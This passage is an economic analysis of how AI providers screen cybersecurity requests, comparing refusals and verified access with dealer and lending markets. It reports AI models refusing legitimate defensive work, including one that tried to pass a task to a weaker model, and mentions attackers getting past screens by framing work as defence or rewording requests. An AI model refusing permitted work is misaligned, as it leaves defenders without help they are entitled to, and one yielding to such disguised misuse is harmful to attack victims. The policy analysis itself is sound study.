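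OpenAI forbids customers to share or sell access without its written consent. If somebody uses a customer's account in breach of the terms, the customer must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties, and the usual limit on liability doesn't apply. These terms make selling access riskier, but more so for an established company than for someone with few assets.

Anthropic also tries to keep verified firms from becoming unofficial resellers. A firm needs separate approval to serve its own clients. Its staff may use Claude and deliver finished work, but Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly.

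The penalties that deter someone from selling access don't apply to a thief, so the best defence against theft is to make stolen credentials less useful. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires customers to replace API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require a form of login that fake websites can't easily capture. If the extortionist's $50,000 benefit accrued evenly over a year, a week of access would be worth about $960, but a week may be enough for one profitable attack.

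### Retail orders sent to separate dealers

Stock markets also separate customers who seem safe. A broker with many small investors may send their orders to a separate dealer, who pays for them. Most of these investors are liquidity traders, so the dealer loses less to informed traders and can share the saving with the broker or the customers. Battalio and Holden (2001) cite a 1991 industry report that found it was standard practice for such dealers to exclude orders from professional traders. It is easy to check whether somebody trades professionally, and the broker often knows already.

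This is the cream-skimming mentioned earlier, and it widens the spread on the main exchange. In the example of a share that will be worth $98 or $102, the spread was 40 cents when ten of every hundred orders were informed. If a separate dealer takes 40 of the liquidity orders, ten of the remaining 60 orders are informed and the spread rises to 67 cents.

Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara (1996), in *Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?*, tested whether cream-skimming happens. They studied shares that traded in both New York and Cincinnati and were known to be involved in such payment arrangements. Like VPIN, their statistical model uses the pattern of trades to estimate how much private information the orders carry. The orders executed in the two cities differed significantly in information content, and the difference was consistent with cream-skimming. If the orders had been equally informative, the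 payments might simply have been a way for dealers to share profits with brokers.

### The users who stay in the general service

Verified access can have the same effect on an AI service. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 benign requests and 500 misuse requests, and that 80 per cent of the benign requests but only 5 per cent of the misuse requests move to a verified channel.

| | Benign requests | Misuse requests | Misuse ratio |
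|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.0005 |
| Verified channel | 800,000 | 25 | 0.00003 |
| General channel | 200,000 | 475 | 0.0024 |

With the classifier from the earlier worked example, the refusal rule would reject about 0.4 per cent of benign requests in the verified channel and, at first, 11 per cent in the general channel. The general channel's misuse ratio is also well above the threshold of about 0.00098 at which refusals and departures start to keep increasing each other, so its false refusal rate would climb to about 98 per cent.

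The split still raises the total value of the service. Once users have finished leaving, it is worth about 76 per cent of its maximum, compared with 45 per cent without a split, because verified users get many more answers. But almost none of the other 200,000 benign requests now receive an answer, whereas about half would have without the split. Some of the people making those requests may not have bothered to apply for verification, and a stricter screen would give them a reason to. An independent biologist may be unable to qualify without an institution.

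A small verified programme would do much less damage. If it still took 5 per cent of the misuse, it would have to take about 52 per cent of benign requests before the general channel passed the runaway point. Security specialists are a small share of all users, so their departure would hardly change the channel's overall ratio of misuse to benign requests. But they may well send most of the legitimate requests about exploits, so the ratio for that subject could rise sharply.

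Even a sharp rise does not have to hurt the people who stay in the general channel, because the split adds no misuse. That channel has 475 misuse requests instead of 500, and if the provider kept the old threshold, it would refuse no larger a share of similar benign requests than before. The refusal rule becomes stricter only because there are fewer benign answers to weigh against roughly the same harm. A provider that also took into account the loss of users driven away would refuse about 2.8 per cent of benign requests in the general channel and keep about 75 per cent of the channel's benign use.

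The higher ratio also matters less if the general model can do less harm. If only the verified channel offered the dangerous abilities, and the harm from each remaining misuse request fell from 1,000 times the benefit of a benign answer to about 210 times, the refusal rule would be no stricter than before.

Verification may also make the general screen more accurate, because the specialists who verify themselves send the benign requests most like misuse. Dealers, by contrast, select retail investors, the customers least like informed traders. Once the specialists leave the general channel, the remaining misuse may be easier to recognise. If the average benign and misuse scores were then four standard deviations apart instead of three, the general channel would settle at a false refusal rate of about 4.8 per cent and keep 62 per cent of its benign use.

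### Refusals after approval

Some people are approved quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose request Claude blocked in the morning and whose application Anthropic approved that afternoon. Others complain that approval changes too little. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares the Cyber Verification Program to a bank's checks on its customers, and objects that the program still rejects commands that look unusual or potentially malicious. Commands used in offensive security work often look that way. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common the problem is.

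Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be refused help with work their tier permits. In a support email from September, Anthropic (2026) told a customer to check that the approval covered the right organisation, and then to report the block as a possible false positive. Some blocks occur because, on several products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to particular users or workspaces. Two colleagues at the same approved company can therefore get different answers to the same question.

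Other refusals are deliberate. The same email says ransomware development stays blocked whatever a customer's status. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was not yet releasing its Mythos models generally because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. OpenAI doesn't expect identity checks to stop all misuse, and keeps its other safeguards in place. When it announced GPT-6 Cyber in November, it said it had trained the model to be more cautious about users' intentions, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026).

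The refusal rule supports keeping some limits where the possible harm is extreme. Suppose each of the 25 misuse requests in the verified channel could do a million times as much harm as a benign answer does good. The provider should then refuse about 36 per cent of verified users' benign requests, even before any of those users leave, compared with about 72 per cent of benign requests without verification. If each misuse request could do only a thousand times as much harm as a benign answer does good, the harm from all 25 would equal about 3 per cent of the benefit of the verified benign requests, so the channel would be worth running without a screen.

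## The Hugging Face investigation: refused defenders change models

A user who gets a refusal can apply for verified access or take the work to another model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, switched models in July 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into its systems. Other defenders have described doing the same. If many defenders leave, misuse will make up a larger share of the remaining requests, unless attackers leave too.

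### What the refusals cost Hugging Face

The intruding models left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and the credentials it referenced inside the company.

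Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first, but its later technical report says that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Falling back from Fable to Opus might therefore not have helped much.

A refusal can interrupt a long task even if the screen flags few requests. Suppose the agents had read the log in 170 batches of about 100 events. If the screen flagged 1 per cent of batches at random, the agents would have had an 18 per cent chance of finishing without a refusal.

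Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost by changing models. It says that its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days, so a team with no alternative model might have lost days. Hugging Face already had the computers and expertise to run another model, and probably lost much less. Cisco Talos writes that the change delayed the response, but doesn't say by how long. OpenAI (2026) says that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion and reconstruct it with open models by the time OpenAI's staff made contact.

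Some people who draw lessons from the case have an interest in it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built on open models, as saying that they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, which said that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Loosening those safeguards also has risks. Soni and Singh report that in recent breaches, attackers tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defense.

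Defenders may find it easier to leave commercial models next time. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a separate post-mortem of the incident, writes on the website of the training organisation SANS that security teams should test an open-weight model before they need one, and Hugging Face gives the same advice. A team that has done this can switch as soon as a commercial model refuses. But the switch need not be permanent, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its verification programme.

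### Other defenders who switched

Andrew Ng (2026), in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he helped create. His team tried Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One stopped early, and the other attempted to hand the work to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

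./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a similar case from November. An engineer asked Claude to look for security problems in his own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. He considered applying for verification, but objected to waiting several days, showing identification and giving up any exemption from data retention. Instead he used GLM-5.3, running on servers in the European Union, to prove the problem was real, fix it and check the fix.

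His case also casts some doubt on Cisco Talos's claim that most defenders can't switch models the way Hugging Face did, because a small team can rent access to an open-weight model without owning the hardware. But renting may not suit an organisation that can't send its data to any outside company.

Some security firms use local models for confidentiality alone. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), the technical director of Crowdfense said his colleagues use leading cloud models mainly to work out how existing programs function. They look for vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems so the material never leaves their control. An undisclosed vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars. SRLabs, a security-testing firm, says many clients in finance and government don't want their source code sent to a cloud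 service. These firms would keep some work away from commercial models even if those models never refused, so counting everyone who uses a local model would overstate the effect of screening.

These are all individual reports, some from people angry enough about a refusal to write about it. Defenders who got an answer, or reworded a request and carried on, had less reason to publish anything. The reports show that some benign users leave because of refusals, but not what share do.

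### How often models refuse defensive work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the Scale Labs study mentioned earlier, provides the best available numbers on refusals. It found that words such as "exploit" made refusals much more likely. The study uses 2,390 exchanges from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose.

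The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6 per cent. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests for system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), the highest rate for any task. They also refused 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software and 22.7 per cent of requests to assess vulnerabilities.

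The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed these phrases from the refused requests and tried again, the first group's refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Part of that fall could be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a second try.

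A provider has good reason to give little weight to a claim of permission, since an attacker can type the same words just as easily. But it should treat the claim as a sign of misuse only if misusers make it more often than benign users do. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

The refusal rates are approximate because the researchers' software counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a check of 200 answers, it counted 50 per cent as refusals, while human readers counted 35 per cent, so the researchers treat their rates as upper bounds. The software's refusal rate was also about four times as high in this sample as in the full set of answers, so the overall rate can't simply be scaled down by the same proportion.

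The models date from 2024, and no comparable measurement of defenders' requests to 2026 models appears to exist. Refusal rates could be higher now, because providers have added separate classifiers, or lower, because some of those classifiers have become more precise. Alex Levinson, who co-wrote the study, says in an article reposted by Telkom University (2026) that safeguards had been obstructing his team's work since 2023. Refusals are not new, but defenders now have better alternatives.

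### Who gains most by switching

Suppose an answer from a commercial model is worth $10 to anyone who asks, and a refusal is worth nothing. Suppose also that the model refuses 12 per cent of an ordinary defender's requests, 44 per cent of a hardening specialist's and 77 per cent of a misuser's (the catch rate in the earlier worked example). An average request is then worth $8.80 to the ordinary defender, $5.60 to the specialist and $2.30 to the misuser. Each switches to an open-weight model that never refuses if its answers are worth more to them than that.

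| Value of an open-weight answer | Who switches |
|---|---|
| $2 | Nobody |
| $5 | The misuser |
| $7 | The misuser and the hardening specialist |
| $9.50 | All three |

As open-weight models improve, more people switch even if commercial providers never change their screens. Misusers leave first in this example because the screen refuses them most. But if they reword their requests until 90 per cent get through, an average request is worth $9 to them, minus the trouble of rewording, and they may stay longer than either defender. Defenders can reword requests too, but may not have time during an attack.

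Open-weight models have improved quickly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the frontier. Less than two months later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can still remove those safeguards.

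### Where the attackers go

Attackers use these models as well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It explained that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

That doesn't necessarily mean attackers left the commercial providers. Some may never have used a commercial model and started only when a cheap alternative appeared. Those who buy resold access still use a commercial model, but through somebody else's account. Their requests stay in the provider's traffic and may look like an ordinary customer's.

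Cisco Talos says that state-sponsored attackers moved to models on their own computers after commercial providers banned them, but it gives no numbers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, predicts a black market in access to open-weight models, which would let attackers switch without buying hardware.

Other attackers have kept using Claude. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen API keys, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator, all of whom used Claude in campaigns against multiple victims. The report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, according to CyberScoop. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, so for most of that period attackers had weaker alternatives than they do now.

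A provider's threat reports also can't show how many attackers have left. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it banned half as many the next year, misusers might have left or become better at hiding, or Anthropic might have investigated less. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may avoid them for that reason.

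The case for refusing defenders is also weaker when attackers can easily switch models and defenders can't. The fallback version of the refusal rule applies here, with the open-weight model in place of the weaker commercial one. If that model is 90 per cent as useful to both groups, a refusal takes away only a tenth of the defender's benefit and prevents only a tenth of the attacker's harm, so the threshold stays at 10. But if only the attacker can use it, a refusal takes away the defender's full benefit, and the threshold rises to 100. The provider should then flag only about 0.1 per cent of benign requests instead of 1.2 per cent, even though this lowers its catch rate from 77 to 49 per cent.

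### Whether the misuse ratio rises

If a share *x* of benign requests and a share *y* of misuse requests leave, the misuse ratio changes from *m* to

*m* × (1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*).

The ratio of misuse to benign requests rises only if *x* is larger than *y*, meaning that benign use falls by a larger percentage than misuse. In an earlier example, 20 per cent of benign requests and 2 per cent of misuse requests left, and the ratio rose from 0.001 to about 0.0012. If 40 per cent of misuse requests had left instead, the ratio would have fallen to 0.00075, and the refusal rule would have allowed a looser screen, reversing the exit loop.

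The published evidence isn't enough to tell which of these is happening. It shows that both groups have reasons to leave and that some members of each have stayed. A falling ratio wouldn't necessarily mean fewer victims, because attackers who leave can continue with an open-weight model.

A provider could measure how refusals affect benign users by comparing people whose requests scored just above the classifier's threshold with those whose requests scored just below it. The two groups should be almost identical, except that only one was refused. If the refused group sent 10 per cent fewer requests than the other over the next month, the refusals would be the likely cause. The provider could make the same comparison for accounts it later identified as misusers, but would miss the ones it never caught.

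Reviewing a random sample of all requests would help to find those, but the sample would have to be very large. At a misuse ratio of 0.0001, a provider would need to review about two million requests from before a change in its screen and another two million from after it to distinguish a 20 per cent rise in the ratio from chance. A smaller sample would be enough for security requests, where misuse is probably more common.

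No provider appears to publish how many users leave after a refusal, or an estimate of its misuse ratio. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that developers measure the safety of their models privately and do not have to release the results. Cisco Talos advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests. If enough teams pooled their counts, outsiders could estimate the false refusal rate for defensive work, but they would still need the providers' records to find out whether attackers were leaving faster than defenders.

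## Where the information asymmetry differs

A dealer can tell from its own accounts whether toxic traders are leaving, because it loses money on their trades. An AI provider has no such record, since most misuse harms other people and happens out of the provider's sight. The table compares the provider's position with the earlier cases. Distillation has a separate row because it harms the provider itself.

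| Case | What the customer knows and the screener doesn't | Who bears the loss | Screener's tools | When errors come to light | Where refused customers go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share dealer | The asset's value | Dealer | Spread | Seconds to days | Nobody is refused, but some choose not to trade |
| Currency dealer | That a quote is out of date | Dealer | Spread, last look | Seconds, even for rejected trades | Other dealers |
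| Insurer | Their own risk | Insurer | Price, medical records, rejection | Years | Employers' group policies, or no cover |
| Lender | Whether they will repay | Lender | Loan terms, data, rejection | Months or years, for accepted applicants only | Other lenders |
| Bank looking for criminals | Where the money comes from or goes | Mostly outsiders, and the bank if fined | Checks, account closure | Late or never | Other banks and payment firms |
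| AI provider, most misuse | Their own intent | Mostly outsiders | Refusal, fallback, bans, verified access | Late or never | Other providers, open-weight models |
| AI provider, distillation | Their own intent | Mostly the provider | Refusal, bans, charges for refused requests | Sometimes within weeks | New accounts, resellers, other providers |

### Intent and danger

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the trader knows the asset's value and the dealer doesn't, but the reverse can also happen. Rüdiger and Vigier's *Who Acquires Information in Dealer Markets?* models a market where dealers and traders can pay the same price to learn an asset's value. Only the dealers buy the information when it is cheap and few traders are speculators, and only the speculators buy it when it is expensive and speculators are common.

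Only the user of an AI model knows what they intend to do with an answer, but the provider may know more about how much harm that answer could do. The provider can hire experts to test its model and spread the cost over millions of requests, while someone planning a poisoning may not know which of ten questions would help them most.

Suppose nine of those questions have textbook answers that would each let a misuser do harm of 10*b*, and the tenth would allow harm of 10,000*b*. One misuse request arrives for every thousand benign ones. A provider that knows which question is which can answer the nine freely, because the expected harm from each is a hundredth of *b*, and screen only the tenth. A provider that knows only the average harm, about 1,009*b*, would expect slightly more harm than benefit from every question, so without further evidence about the users, it would refuse all ten.

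A refusal can reveal what the provider knows. Rüdiger and Vigier find that a dealer's prices leak its information to traders when they see the quotes before they order. If a screen blocks only the tenth question in a series, a misuser can infer which step is critical. A broader screen reveals less but refuses more benign users.

A dealer's ignorance is temporary, because the dealer learns from the pattern of orders and the traders' private information eventually becomes public. Misusers of AI have many different aims, so their requests don't combine to reveal one underlying fact to the provider.

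### Harm to people outside the service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which suspected members of an extortion group used Claude in attacks that reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. The passengers could not have protected themselves by choosing a different AI provider.

In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) call such victims involuntary bystanders and argue that the case for making online platforms liable is strongest when bystanders suffer the harm. Polinsky and Shavell argue that companies make products safe even without liability because customers will pay more for safety, but Spier and Van Loo respond that this works only if the potential victims are customers who understand the risk. Making wrongdoers pay often fails too, because they may be anonymous, abroad or short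 of money, while the platform may be earning money from them.

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that charges safe and harmful businesses the same price and can pay to detect the harmful ones. To apply the model to an AI provider, suppose a benign user would pay up to $1 for an answer, a misuser would pay up to $3, and each misuse request does $100 of harm, for which misusers never pay damages. The provider charges $1, and if it isn't liable for the harm, it doesn't screen, because it would lose $1 for each misuser it blocked.

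Once the provider has to pay more than $1 for each misuse request it answers, it has a reason to screen. In Hua and Spier's model, the best liability here is $98, slightly less than the full harm of $100. They count the misuser's $3 benefit, so society loses $97 from each misuse request, which is also what the provider loses when it earns $1 and pays $98. If the misuser's gains and losses don't count, the best liability is the full $100.

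In the model, the ordinary price alone would keep misusers out if each expected to pay just over $2 in penalties, because the answer would then be worth less than $1 to them. Identity checks that make prosecution more likely can therefore replace some screening.

But the model assumes that the platform's price captures the full value of access to a safe customer, which is rarely true for AI users. If a provider that considers only its own profit earns *r* from each benign answer and pays *w* for each misuse request it answers, it will refuse when

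*L* > *r*/(*wm*).

If users don't leave, the best threshold for society is *b*/(*hm*). The provider's best threshold is the same when *w*/*h* = *r*/*b*, that is, when the provider's share of the harm equals its share of the benefit.

Suppose the provider earns a fifth of the benefit. In the earlier example, full liability would lower its threshold from 10 to 2 and raise the false refusal rate from 1.2 to 4.2 per cent. Liability for a fifth of the harm would give the right threshold, but the provider would then get only a fifth of the gains from a better classifier while paying its full cost, so it would invest too little. Full liability combined with a penalty for false refusals could correct both problems, if someone could reliably identify the false refusals.

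Hua and Spier find that liability should be the same or higher when a screen sometimes blocks safe businesses, because the lost revenue discourages screening. The result depends partly on their assumption that even safe businesses do some harm, so blocking one by mistake still prevents some harm. Refusing a harmless question has no such benefit, so the result is less convincing for AI.

Copyright law provides some evidence that liability changes how platforms screen. American platforms have broad immunity for what their users post, but they can lose protection against copyright claims if they don't remove infringing material once notified. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99 per cent of them automated. They also cite complaints that platforms remove lawful material to keep their protection.

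Liability would probably have less effect on AI misuse, because victims seldom know which model, if any, helped the attacker. A film studio, by contrast, can find a copy of its film online and complain. Concern for reputation has the same weakness. Suppose the provider in the example isn't legally liable, but loses as much as the victims whenever someone traces the harm to its model, which happens in one case in 50. Its threshold would be 100 instead of 10, and its catch rate would fall from 77 to 49 per cent.

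*Platform Liability and Reputational Sanctions*, by Manna, De Chiara and colleagues, finds that adding liability to reputational pressure can either increase or decrease investment in safety.

### When the provider is the victim

Distillation gives the provider a much stronger commercial reason to screen. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

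ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The two Alibaba figures may cover different periods.

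The figures in the June letter average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many programmers would exceed. Anthropic found the earlier campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

Anthropic also got unusually good feedback. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the campaign's timing against the company's public plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

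These are Anthropic's own accounts of its competitors. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back Chinese rivals and notes that distillation is a common technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but it objects to the fake accounts and to companies copying its model against its terms.

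Having more to lose doesn't ensure that the screen works. Anthropic's September report covers misuse from cyberattacks to fraud, and the only case involving its Fable or Mythos models was distillation. But the report presents notable cases rather than a representative sample, so it may be weak evidence of how often each kind of misuse succeeds.

A provider may also screen too strictly for distillation. Part of its loss from distillation is a gain to the rival's customers, who get a better or cheaper model, and the provider has no commercial reason to count that gain. Anthropic argues that the public loses too, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Both could be true, but the provider has a commercial reason to emphasise the public's loss.

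### Feedback that rarely arrives

A currency dealer can tell from the price within seconds of a trade whether the trade was toxic. It can do the same for a trade it rejects, because the price moves whether or not the dealer accepts. A lender eventually learns which of its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An AI provider rarely learns what anyone did with an answer, and can't observe what a refused user would have done with one.

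The provider can't easily estimate the misuse ratio and the catch rate separately. Suppose reviewers examine the flagged requests and confirm 77 cases of misuse for every million benign requests. There may have been 100 misuse requests and a catch rate of 77 per cent, or 1,000 and a catch rate of 7.7 per cent. The provider would see 77 confirmed cases either way, but the screen would have missed 23 requests in the first case and 923 in the second.

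A provider that mistakes a fall in its catch rate for a fall in misuse can relax its screen just when misuse has become harder to detect. Suppose misusers disguise their requests as in the earlier example, and the catch rate falls from 77 to 39 per cent. Confirmed misuse then falls from 77 to 39 requests per million benign ones. A provider that still believed its catch rate was 77 per cent would conclude that misuse had halved and, under the refusal rule, double its threshold. It would then catch even less misuse and relax the screen again. The catch rate would eventually settle at about 29 per cent, with 71 misuse requests getting through, up from 23 before the disguises. A dealer who made a similar mistake would soon see the losses.

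Outside reports can partly check these estimates. If police identified 20 accounts that criminals had used, and the screen had already flagged 10 of them, the provider might estimate that it catches about half of such accounts. That estimate would probably be too low, because misusers whom the screen had stopped completely would have committed no crime for the police to investigate. Reports can also arrive late. In the September report, an attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks and compromised a French retail chain during that time.

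### Rare disasters

A dealer can detect a pricing mistake quickly because its losses are small and frequent. In the example of the share worth $1 or $11, suppose the dealer charges $6.50 because it believes that 10 per cent of customers are informed, when 20 per cent are. It loses an average of 50 cents per sale. Over 1,000 sales of unrelated shares with the same odds, luck would typically change that average by only about 16 cents, so the dealer would notice the loss.

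A provider might never see the losses that matter most. Suppose its service gives benign users $1 billion of benefit a year, and its only serious risk is a catastrophe that would do $10 billion of harm. The service breaks even if the annual chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Even at that risk, it has a 35 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. Ten safe years would therefore be weak evidence that the service was worth running.

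The break-even condition can include a catastrophe in the average harm, *h*, but the average then depends mostly on a probability that nobody can measure well. The condition also treats a disaster as acceptable if enough other people each gain a little, which many people would reject when the disaster involves mass death.

Liability is weaker here as well. If the provider has $2 billion in assets, it can pay at most a fifth of the harm from a $10 billion catastrophe. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, its expected liability is $20 million a year, but the expected harm is $100 million. Spier and Van Loo worry about wrongdoers who are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, and a large enough disaster would put the provider in that position.

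One response is to close the most dangerous subjects to unverified users. Suppose answers about biology are worth $50 million a year to benign users in that group. If a catastrophe would do $10 billion of harm, closing the subject is worthwhile only if it cuts the annual risk of one by more than half a percentage point. Most questions about biology pose almost no such risk, so the provider would give up a large benefit from harmless answers to block a few dangerous ones.

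Closing a narrow topic to unverified users is much easier to justify. If answers about it were worth only $100,000 a year to the benign users among them, and misuse could do $1 trillion of harm, lowering the annual probability of that harm by one in ten million would be enough. The provider can't see users' intentions, but it can use what it knows about the danger of particular answers. Some risk would remain from verified users and from projects split into harmless-looking questions.

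A provider can therefore reasonably block all questions on a topic where an answer could contribute substantially to a catastrophe and isn't easy to get elsewhere. Blocking all of biology is a poor policy, as the blocked question about giraffes shows.

### When someone else says yes

A currency dealer who rejects a toxic trade avoids the loss even if the trader finds another dealer. But if an AI provider refuses a misuser who then gets an equally good answer elsewhere, the refusal prevents no harm to the victims. In Obidzinski and Verdier's model, criminals whom the monopoly rejects can still use its competitors, which do not screen users.

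Lenders have a related problem because a rejected applicant can apply to another bank. If three banks each catch 77 per cent of bad borrowers and make independent mistakes, 54 per cent of bad borrowers can get a loan from at least one of them. The bank that approves a loan may be the one that misjudged the borrower, which is a form of what economists call the winner's curse.

Applicants rejected by one lender also worsen the mix at the next. In the AI example, the first provider refuses about 11,700 benign requests and 77 misuse requests, so the ratio of misuse to benign requests among them is 66 times that of its original traffic. If they all went to a second provider that already had a million benign requests and 100 misuse requests, its ratio would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.000175. Under the refusal rule, it would then wrongly refuse 1.9 per cent of benign requests instead of 1.2 per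 cent, which would also hurt its existing users. A bank has a strong reason to investigate such newcomers because it will lose money on the bad loans, but an AI provider has less reason if outsiders bear the harm.

Each provider might also conclude that its own screen is pointless. Suppose there are two providers and misusers try both. If only one screens, every misuser gets an answer from the other. If both screen and each catches 77 per cent of misusers, together they stop 59 per cent if their mistakes are independent, and 77 per cent if they catch exactly the same people. Each provider can therefore be right that misusers would get the answer elsewhere, even though screening by both would prevent much of the harm. Open-weight models weaken this case for cooperation wherever they can give an equally useful answer.

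Lenders can share credit records, and AI providers have begun to share some information about distillation. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms.

A shared record of refusals would be riskier for benign users. In the worked example, a previous refusal has an evidence ratio of about 66, above the threshold of 10, so a second provider following the refusal rule would refuse the same person on that evidence alone. Yet nearly all the recorded refusals would be of benign requests, many of them probably from the same specialists. These people could lose access to every provider because of one classifier's mistake. Providers would do better to ask for verification after an unconfirmed refusal elsewhere, and refuse automatically only after confirmed misuse.
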